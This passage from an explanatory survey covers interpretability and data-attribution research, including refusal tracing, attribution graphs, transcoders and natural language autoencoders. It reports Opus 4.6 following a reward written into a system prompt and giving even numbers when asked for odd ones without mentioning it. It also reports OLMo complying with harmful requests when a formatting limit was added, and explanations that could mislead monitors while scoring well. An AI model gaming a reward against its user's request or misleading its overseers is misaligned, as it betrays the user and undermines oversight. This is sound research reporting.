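OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which is to retrain without the rewarded responses. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) does this for an artificial word habit in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Nautiyal first used ten fine-tuning examples to teach the model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During GRPO training, some of the rollouts that contained QZXBT then received a bonus. When Nautiyal removed the rollouts that had received the bonus and retrained, the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT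 fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random didn't change the share.

Attribution methods were much less successful at finding the responsible rollouts. In a later version of the experiment, which limited the bonus to early training, gradient-based methods were more than four times as accurate as chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, was about as accurate, and it beat all of those methods in two of the three runs.

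The way GRPO works explains this. If all the rollouts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the weights. The bonus creates score differences within groups, so steps where it applies tend to have large gradients. A ranking can therefore look accurate just because it puts the steps that changed the model most at the top. Among those steps, no method was clearly better than chance at picking out the rewarded rollouts.

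Individual tokens were more informative, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments. In all three runs, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone aligned with the gradient for producing the word in real responses.

### Labelling the sources in advance

Post-training examples can also cause unwanted behaviour without any reward. Malformed fine-tuning data caused one model to answer English questions in Russian, and fine-tuning can add moral biases. Developers often respond by removing or reweighting a whole dataset, so they may only need to know which dataset caused the behaviour.

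In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the model itself to name the dataset behind an answer. During training, each example appears once in its normal form and once with a debug marker before the prompt and a tag for its dataset after the response. After training, a developer who puts the marker before a prompt gets a dataset tag along with the answer.

They fine-tuned two models of 8 billion parameters on four datasets, including medical questions and facts about invented authors, and then used GRPO on a fifth dataset of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. On questions held out from training, the models identified the right dataset 95.9% and 95.7% of the time, averaged over the five datasets, compared with 58% and 57% for BM25.

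This doesn't establish that the models can report what caused their answers. A separate classifier with a billion parameters, trained to recognise the datasets, scored 98.0% and 98.6%, so the text alone is enough to tell the datasets apart. The dataset counted as correct was the one the question came from, and Mo and colleagues didn't retrain without a dataset to see whether the answers changed.

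In the method's favour, the tags remained accurate when the researchers turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice tests with one-letter answers. On one of these tests, the accuracy of methods that match answers to training text fell to nearly zero. But the model's input still included the question, which gives away the subject. In the goblin case, OpenAI would have needed to add tags before training, and a goblin in an answer about spreadsheets might well have received the tag of a spreadsheet dataset.

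### Tracing refusals to fine-tuning pairs

Models also learn in post-training which requests to refuse. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how individual fine-tuning pairs, each a prompt with a response, affect refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more recognisable features, and kept 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a coefficient for each feature, to predict the log-probability of the words "I can't":

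$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $X$ contains the features' activations on several thousand prompts, $Y$ contains the log-probabilities, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the coefficients in $W$ small.

The researchers assembled 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with answers as fine-tuning pairs. They took a single training step on each pair and estimated how the coefficients would change. A coefficient can change because the feature's activations change or because refusals become more or less likely. Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 2 on two prompts, and the refusals to those prompts have log-probabilities of −2 and −4. Ignoring $\lambda$, the feature's coefficient is −2. If the log-probabilities rise to −1 and −2, the coefficient becomes −1. If the activations double instead, the coefficient also becomes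 −1, although refusals are no more likely. The method distinguishes these cases by calculating the two effects separately.

One feature responded to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Its coefficient was negative, and the model refused only 32% of the 50 prompts that activated it most, compared with 42.9% of prompts in general. The pair that pushed this coefficient most towards refusal contained a request for reasons someone cannot speak English.

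Some pairs also affected unrelated subjects. One paired a refusal with a request for a story about murdering a warthog. Training on it moved the feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as one would hope. But it also moved the feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and one for copyright requests towards compliance.

These are changes in the fitted formula, which is a poor copy of the model. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the formula correctly predicted whether the model would refuse in 69.6% of cases, while always guessing the more common outcome would be correct in 68.0%. It improved more on guessing with a set of harmful prompts split evenly between refusals and non-refusals, where it was correct in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

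Habibi and colleagues also tested the method by retraining. A reviewer removed pairs whose main effects didn't match their content. The table gives the number of refusals among 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 |
| Mismatched pairs removed | 96 | 28 |

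Removing the pairs prevented ten unnecessary refusals and one necessary one. But the researchers did only one training run and didn't try removing the same number of random pairs. Having fewer refusals in the training data might have been enough to produce the improvement.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026), provides stronger evidence, from a failure that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after instruction tuning, but after preference training it often complied if they came with a formatting instruction. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied when the request set a limit of 50 words.

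The researchers collected 150 such requests. For each, they subtracted the activations for the earlier refusal from the activations for the later, compliant answer, and averaged the differences into one direction. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected response from the activations for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with that direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

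Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced them by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Luo and colleagues also found that changing the responses did more than deleting the examples. Twenty language models had generated the preference data, and leaving out the data from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%.

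Two other ways of ranking the pairs, one based on gradients and one on a language model's toxicity ratings, worked better when the fewest pairs were removed but worse when 30,000 were removed. They also cost about ten times as much or more. The problem also occurs with other models and data. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that preference training on two other open datasets improved models' general performance but made them less robust to certain harmful requests.

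## Tracing the steps from Dallas to Austin inside a model

Searching the training data can show where a model may have learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, but not how it uses that fact to answer a particular prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin".

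A person would probably answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model could do the same, or it could have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training text. The output is "Austin" either way, but Texas isn't in the prompt, so a model that takes the two steps has to represent Texas somewhere in its activations, and replacing that representation with another state's should change the answer.

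Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both the two steps and a shortcut, but first they had to break the activations down into units that people can recognise.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

When a model represents more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition, unrelated features share neurons. This makes single neurons hard to interpret.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and represents three features, each as a different combination of values:

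| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Jazz | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

All three features affect neuron 1, so its value alone doesn't show which of them is present. A later layer can still distinguish them by computing a score for each feature, multiplying the neurons' values by that feature's two numbers and adding the results. For a text about Texas, the neurons have values of 1 and 0, which gives Texas a score of 1 and the other features −0.5 each. If the later layer sets negative scores to zero, only the Texas score remains.

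This stops working well when several features are active at once. For a text about jazz in Texas, the neurons have values of 0.5 and 0.87, and both features score only 0.5. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of subjects.

### From sparse autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders, like the one in Habibi and colleagues' study of refusals, to undo superposition. The autoencoder converts an activation from the language model into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many features at once. In the example above, the autoencoder should learn separate features for Texas, jazz and chess. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

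A sparse autoencoder describes what the model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, also using only a few active features. Researchers can therefore replace the block with the transcoder and calculate how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one.

An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. This leads to long chains of features, because models often strengthen the same information from layer to layer. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. They used a cross-layer transcoder instead, in which a feature reads from one layer but can add to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones:

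$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the feed-forward block. The encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ determine what a feature responds to, and the decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ determine what it adds to each layer. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

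In the layer-by-layer version, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other across several layers. In the cross-layer version, the chain of Copenhagen features shrank to features in layer 1. That makes the graph easier to read, but it can hide part of the computation, in this case the reinforcement between the Copenhagen and Denmark features.

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version.

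### The replacement model

Replacing every feed-forward block with the transcoder's prediction produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often its most probable next token matched the original model's. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens wouldn't inflate the figure. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model (not Haiku) matched on 50% of these prompts.

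The replacement's output differs from the original's too often for researchers to rely on it to explain a particular answer, so they correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between each feed-forward block's output and the transcoder's prediction. They then add these differences to the replacement as fixed amounts, which appear in the graph as error nodes. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much of the block's output the features leave unexplained.

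They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much an attention head takes from each earlier token. They do the same with normalisation, which rescales the activations. With both fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.

The corrections guarantee that the corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Getting that evidence requires changing something and checking whether both respond alike.

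### Edges and pruning

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely next tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} \qquad\qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The vector $d_{s,\ell}$ is what the source adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that the target responds to. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries the source's addition forward to the target through the fixed attention heads. The sum covers every layer from the source's layer $\ell_s$ up to the one before the target's layer $\ell_t$.

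An example graph with invented numbers has three nodes: a "Dallas" feature, a "Texas" feature and the logit for "Austin". The "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2, and the "Texas" feature has a threshold of 2.

| Edge | Source activation | Connection | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Texas → Austin | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Dallas → Austin | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The input to "Texas" is 3, which exceeds the threshold, so its activation is also 3. The logit for "Austin" receives 2.4 through "Texas" and 0.6 directly from "Dallas", for a total of 3.0. Switching off "Texas" reduces the logit to 0.6.

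An edge measures a contribution on one prompt and doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large change. Suppose the activation of "Dallas" is halved to 1. If the logit fell in proportion, it would drop to 1.5. But the input to "Texas" is now 1.5, which is below the threshold, so "Texas" switches off and the logit receives only 0.3.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and convert each node's incoming edges to shares that add up to 1. They then measure a node's influence on the output by multiplying the shares along each path and adding up all the paths. If $M$ is the table of shares, the total influence is

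$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots$$

where $M$ covers paths of one edge, $M^2$ covers paths of two, and so on. In the example, "Texas" has an influence of 0.8 on "Austin". "Dallas" has 0.2 directly and 1 × 0.8 through Texas, for a total of 1.0.

By default, pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. The calculation ignores whether an influence is positive or negative, so features that work against the answer can survive. One such feature, found for the Dallas prompt, makes "Austin" less likely in contexts where it is the probable next word, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

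A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Researchers make the diagram readable by grouping features that seem to play the same role on that prompt, such as several that respond to Texas in different contexts.

### The Texas step and the shortcut

In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas group and the capitals group both activate features that promote "Austin". The diagram also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call this "shortcut" reasoning.

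The researchers tested the diagram on Haiku itself rather than on the replacement model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "Austin" features became less active, while the capitals group hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened the capitals group but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited the capitals group itself, the model continued with something other than a capital.

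In the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the state. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a similar graph, with California features in place of the Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". The model therefore has a representation of the state that can determine which capital it names. It would not need this representation if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

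The swap doesn't measure how much the Texas step contributes to the ordinary answer. The researchers set features to negative multiples of their original values, which is a stronger change than switching them off. They also had to activate some replacement features more strongly, mostly those representing places other than US states. A strong enough push towards California could produce "Sacramento" even if much of the support for "Austin" normally came from the shortcut.

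Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, concludes that Haiku combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". That goes further than the research paper, which reports that the model combines facts but also uses a shortcut. The shortcut might be a memorised sentence or a looser association between Dallas and Austin. Searching the training text for exact matches, as OLMoTrace does, could help to distinguish these, but Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's training data.

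Because the experiments hold attention fixed, inhibiting a feature almost automatically has the predicted effect on any feature it connects to directly. The effects further along, especially on the model's output, are more informative.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a broader objection to replacement models, comparing them to the model organisms that biologists study in place of the species they care about. Matching the original model's outputs doesn't show that a replacement model uses the same mechanism. The state swap partly answers the objection, because Haiku itself produced "Sacramento", but the features the researchers swapped still came from the transcoder.

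Broader checks gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time in graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. When they made the same change to the corrected replacement model and the original model, the two responded fairly similarly one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. A graph may therefore show the main steps correctly but get many of the details wrong.

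### The same question in other models

Anthropic later helped make the method available for models whose weights are public, including a small Gemma 2 model (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Several groups have since traced the Dallas prompt in other models.

*ADAG* (2026), which groups and labels features automatically, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Steering three weak groups, including one labelled "western state capitals", left "Austin" with a probability of 94 to 97%. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left it at 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. Steering a group associated with the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas", the state instead of its capital, 93.4% of the time. This resembles what happened in Haiku. "Austin" also remained the most likely answer when the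 "Dallas Texas" group was steered, which suggests that Llama, like Haiku, has more than one route to the answer.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares a person's diagram of Gemma's Dallas graph with an automatically generated one. The graph contained 1,182 features. The person selected 22 of them and sorted them into five groups, while the automatic method sorted 458 into eight. A simple diagram with a few boxes therefore depends heavily on which features the person or method selected.

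*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also traced the prompt in Gemma and automatically labelled the signals passing between parts of the model. One signal from the word "Dallas" was labelled "names of major cities beginning with D", and another referred to Dallas and things associated with it. Other signals concerned phrases of the form "X containing Y". A box labelled "Dallas" in a diagram of the model's steps can evidently stand for quite different information.

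### When the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved even in those. They also describe a graph in which the model plans a rhyme before writing the line, but they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

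Attention is the largest gap in these graphs. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model chose that word because "Aunt" came before it, as an induction head would detect. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph similarly shows the model copying the letter of the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

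Error nodes can also block the trace. When someone asked for a password-stealing program in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. The researchers could see features associated with refusing but couldn't trace them back to the request. They measure this problem with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt through features instead of errors. One example graph scored 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders.

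Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain the output. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and other features suppress them when the model recognises a famous name. An explanation of why the model answered would need to include the suppressed features, but they are hard to pick out from the millions of inactive ones.

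Each graph covers one prompt, and graphs are hard to combine into a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Even a simple rule like "say 'during'" therefore seems to be spread over features that are each active in only some contexts.

Labelling the features takes judgement and time, which Anthropic estimates at a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. The labels can also be wrong. The researchers found mistakes in their labels for addition features when they checked them against every pair of two-digit numbers. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do the labelling, with 15 human-annotated graphs as a reference. This could save time, but agreement with people's labels doesn't show that the models' labels are correct.

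### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers can test a method by applying it where they already know much of the answer. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Earlier research had found neurons that together make years after the one in the prompt more likely and earlier years less likely.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on this model. The resulting replacement model predicted tokens with 59% accuracy, which Goodfire considers consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' results. Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the most influential features, and tested them on about 100 prompts with different starting years.

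Many of the features made sense. The one with the most influence on the answer "18" was most active just before later years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Others responded to large numbers in general, such as prices and percentages, and some represented whether a number was odd or even, which Goodfire hadn't expected.

But the features didn't reproduce the neurons' behaviour. The feature behind "18" favoured years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another feature contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and favoured answers between about 10 and 30. Goodfire suspects there are many similar features, which together might produce the comparison that the neurons make more directly.

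The graph therefore helped Goodfire find relevant parts of the computation, but it did not recover the known mechanism. The transcoder may have divided the computation differently from the model. Choosing features from a single prompt probably also contributed to the failure, because it favours features that happen to suit the year 1711. The neuron study had combined results from many prompts.

### Neurons again, and edited models

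Research in 2026 has also questioned whether transcoders are worth using. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a less consistent advantage. With 10 to 100 units active, one widely used set of transcoders for Gemma had higher replacement scores than the model's own neurons, but another type did not. In the words of the paper's subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, superposition may be less of an obstacle to interpreting neurons than the earlier work assumed, at least for some features.

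A transcoder can also become outdated when developers change the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model and kept the original transcoder. The replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but hardly changed on neighbouring prompts. Training the transcoder further on general text didn't fix the problem. Anyone using an old transcoder to study an update would therefore get the poorest explanations on the prompts the update affected.

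Computation is a smaller obstacle once a transcoder exists. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that accept images, and its graph for a simple question about a picture took 20 minutes to compute on one H100 GPU.

### Matryoshka attribution

Attribution graphs are meant to show each step of a computation. A simpler goal is to rank a model's components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, by how much an answer depends on them. Activation patching does this directly but needs a separate run for every component, and testing every combination would take far too many.

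Gradient-based methods estimate the effects of all components at once. The simplest multiplies the difference between a component's values on two prompts by the rate at which the output changes with that component. This estimate can be wrong because the rate can change between the two prompts. The edges have the same weakness in the three-node example, where halving "Dallas" lowered the logit by 2.7 instead of the predicted 1.5. Integrated Gradients reduces the error by averaging the rate over many points between the two prompts.

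Mask-learning methods instead train a set of weights, called a mask, that determines how much of each component to keep. The training rewards masks that preserve the answer while keeping few components. Training can be unstable, though, and each size of component set requires training a separate mask.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one ranking for all sizes. Each component has a score $s_H$, which starts at zero. At every training step, the program picks a random number $k$ of components to keep, and gives each component a mask value of

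$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k) \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_H \alpha_H = k$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their mask values are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 when $k$ is 1.5, and 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k$ is 1. Every value rises with $k$, so a larger set always contains the smaller ones, like the nested dolls the method is named after.

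A mask value of 0.25 mixes one quarter of the component's own value with three quarters of its value from a different prompt. The program runs the model with these mixtures, measures how well they preserve the original answer, and adjusts the scores to preserve it better. After at most a few thousand steps, the program can rank the components by their scores.

Arora and colleagues tested the ranking on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of a model and a task, such as arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the rest with values from another prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this with different numbers of components kept and combines the results into one score. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, and the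 runner-up scored 1.95.

Those numbers exaggerate how much better the explanations are. If sets of every size preserved the preference exactly, the score would be about 1. Scores can exceed 1 because leaving out components that favour the wrong answer makes the preference stronger than in the original model. The calculation also gives most of its weight to large sets, although a small set is more useful as an explanation.

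Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that gives small sets more weight and counts only whether the model still scores the right answer above the alternative. On this measure, their method beat Integrated Gradients for some types of component and scored slightly lower for others. Picking small values of $k$ more often during training put their method ahead but somewhat lowered its main benchmark score. The mask-learning methods did worse on both measures, even when the researchers trained a separate mask for each size, which took about 50 times as much computation.

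In Llama 3.1 8B, the same two attention heads ranked highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months. This suggests that the method found components the model uses for arithmetic in general, not just for the wording of one test. The method can also rank changes to a model's weights during fine-tuning.

One could pair the Dallas prompt with the Oakland version and rank the model's components by how much they preserve "Austin" over "Sacramento". The ranking could include the attention heads that bring information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, whose attention patterns an attribution graph takes as given. But it wouldn't show whether any of the components represents Texas. Someone would still have to examine what they respond to.

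## An English question answered in Russian

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. The researchers investigated with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English. An attribution graph might have shown which features made the first Russian word more likely, but a graph takes hours to interpret, and the researchers had only vague ideas about what to look for.

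*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls these descriptions explanations. In the conversations that switched language, the explanations described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, or whichever language the model went on to use. These explanations led the researchers to faulty fine-tuning data.

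### The word "vodka" and four other languages

One English prompt that the model answered in Russian mentioned vodka, a possible cue for the switch. But the explanations already referred to Russian at tokens before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". So the word wasn't necessary for the switch, although it might have been enough in combination with other cues. The swap doesn't show what those cues were.

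The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the explanations for the names of languages. The language the model eventually answered in appeared persistently, long before the model wrote anything in it, and other foreign languages almost never appeared, so the NLA was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

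These references often appeared before any plausible cue, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. Someone might have translated foreign prompts into English for fine-tuning but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on these pairs would learn to look for traces of the original language in English text and to answer in that language. They later found training data that matched this description.

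The research paper doesn't report retraining the model without those examples, or adding such examples to another model's training to see whether it started switching languages. There is still a strong case that the data caused the switching, because mismatched pairs would directly teach this unusual behaviour. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), refers to training data that "caused" the switching, but the research paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis.

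The evidence that the model holds a belief about the user is weaker. Counting the word "Russian" can't distinguish a representation of the user's first language from one of the answer's language. Training on mismatched pairs could produce either, and both would appear before the answer.

Another experiment makes the first interpretation plausible. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used English essays by writers with nine different first languages. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the writer's first language, either from the essay or from an NLA's explanations of the model's own activations on the essay. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The model evidently represents more about a writer's first language than its answers from the essay show.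 But these essays contained real traces of other languages, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the cues in the Opus prompts as spurious.

### From an activation to English and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation. The activation itself takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the verbalizer's explanation and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

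$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the original activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the explanation, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The average, $\mathbb{E}$, covers many activations and the explanations the verbalizer samples for them.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, which compares the loss with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

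$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

For example, if guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the reconstructor has a loss of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would have an FVE of 1.

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the features a model would need to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

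The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes explanations and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor recovers the activation from them more accurately. The reconstructor continues to train on the same explanations, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of the warm start. The Claude NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

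### Why a high score doesn't require true statements

The loss compares two lists of numbers, and the explanation affects it only through the reconstructor. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Spanish" whenever an activation represented Russian, and "Russian" whenever it represented Spanish. If the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the loss would be unchanged, but the explanations would mislead anyone who read them. More generally, Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that any consistent relabelling the reconstructor can undo leaves every reconstruction score the same.

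The warm start gives the words roughly their ordinary meanings. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested what happens when the warm start contains falsehoods. They trained one NLA normally and another on summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the other had 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

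These NLAs were for a 7-billion-parameter model, and their claims were much less accurate than those of the Opus 4.6 NLA. One reason for the high scores may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to invent everything else. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the score.

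The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. An explanation that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, which average to zero. The reconstructor has to give a single answer, and its best guess is no closer on average than without the explanation. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for narrowing the possibilities.

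### Changing a rhyme

The score can't establish that an explanation is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence. In one test, they edited an explanation and checked whether the model's output changed to match.

They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with a line about a starving rabbit. The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, $\Delta$. Then they steered the model by adding this direction to the activation at the line break:

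$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the change relative to the original activation. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

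The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they could use an NLA for the layer at which earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures in Opus.

The direction might have succeeded just by making the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited text contained it many times. This explanation is simpler than a changed plan.

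### An odd number, with a reward for even ones

The second test avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that defined a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd integer. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the model always gave an odd number. This reward was only text in the prompt and didn't change the weights, unlike the reward behind the goblin habit.

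The explanations described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and built a steering direction as before, averaging over five explanations. They added it at one token, the closing bracket of the line of code. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than a random direction's. All its answers were still numbers. The edit didn't introduce the word "odd", so the direction probably wasn't just promoting a word from the edited text.

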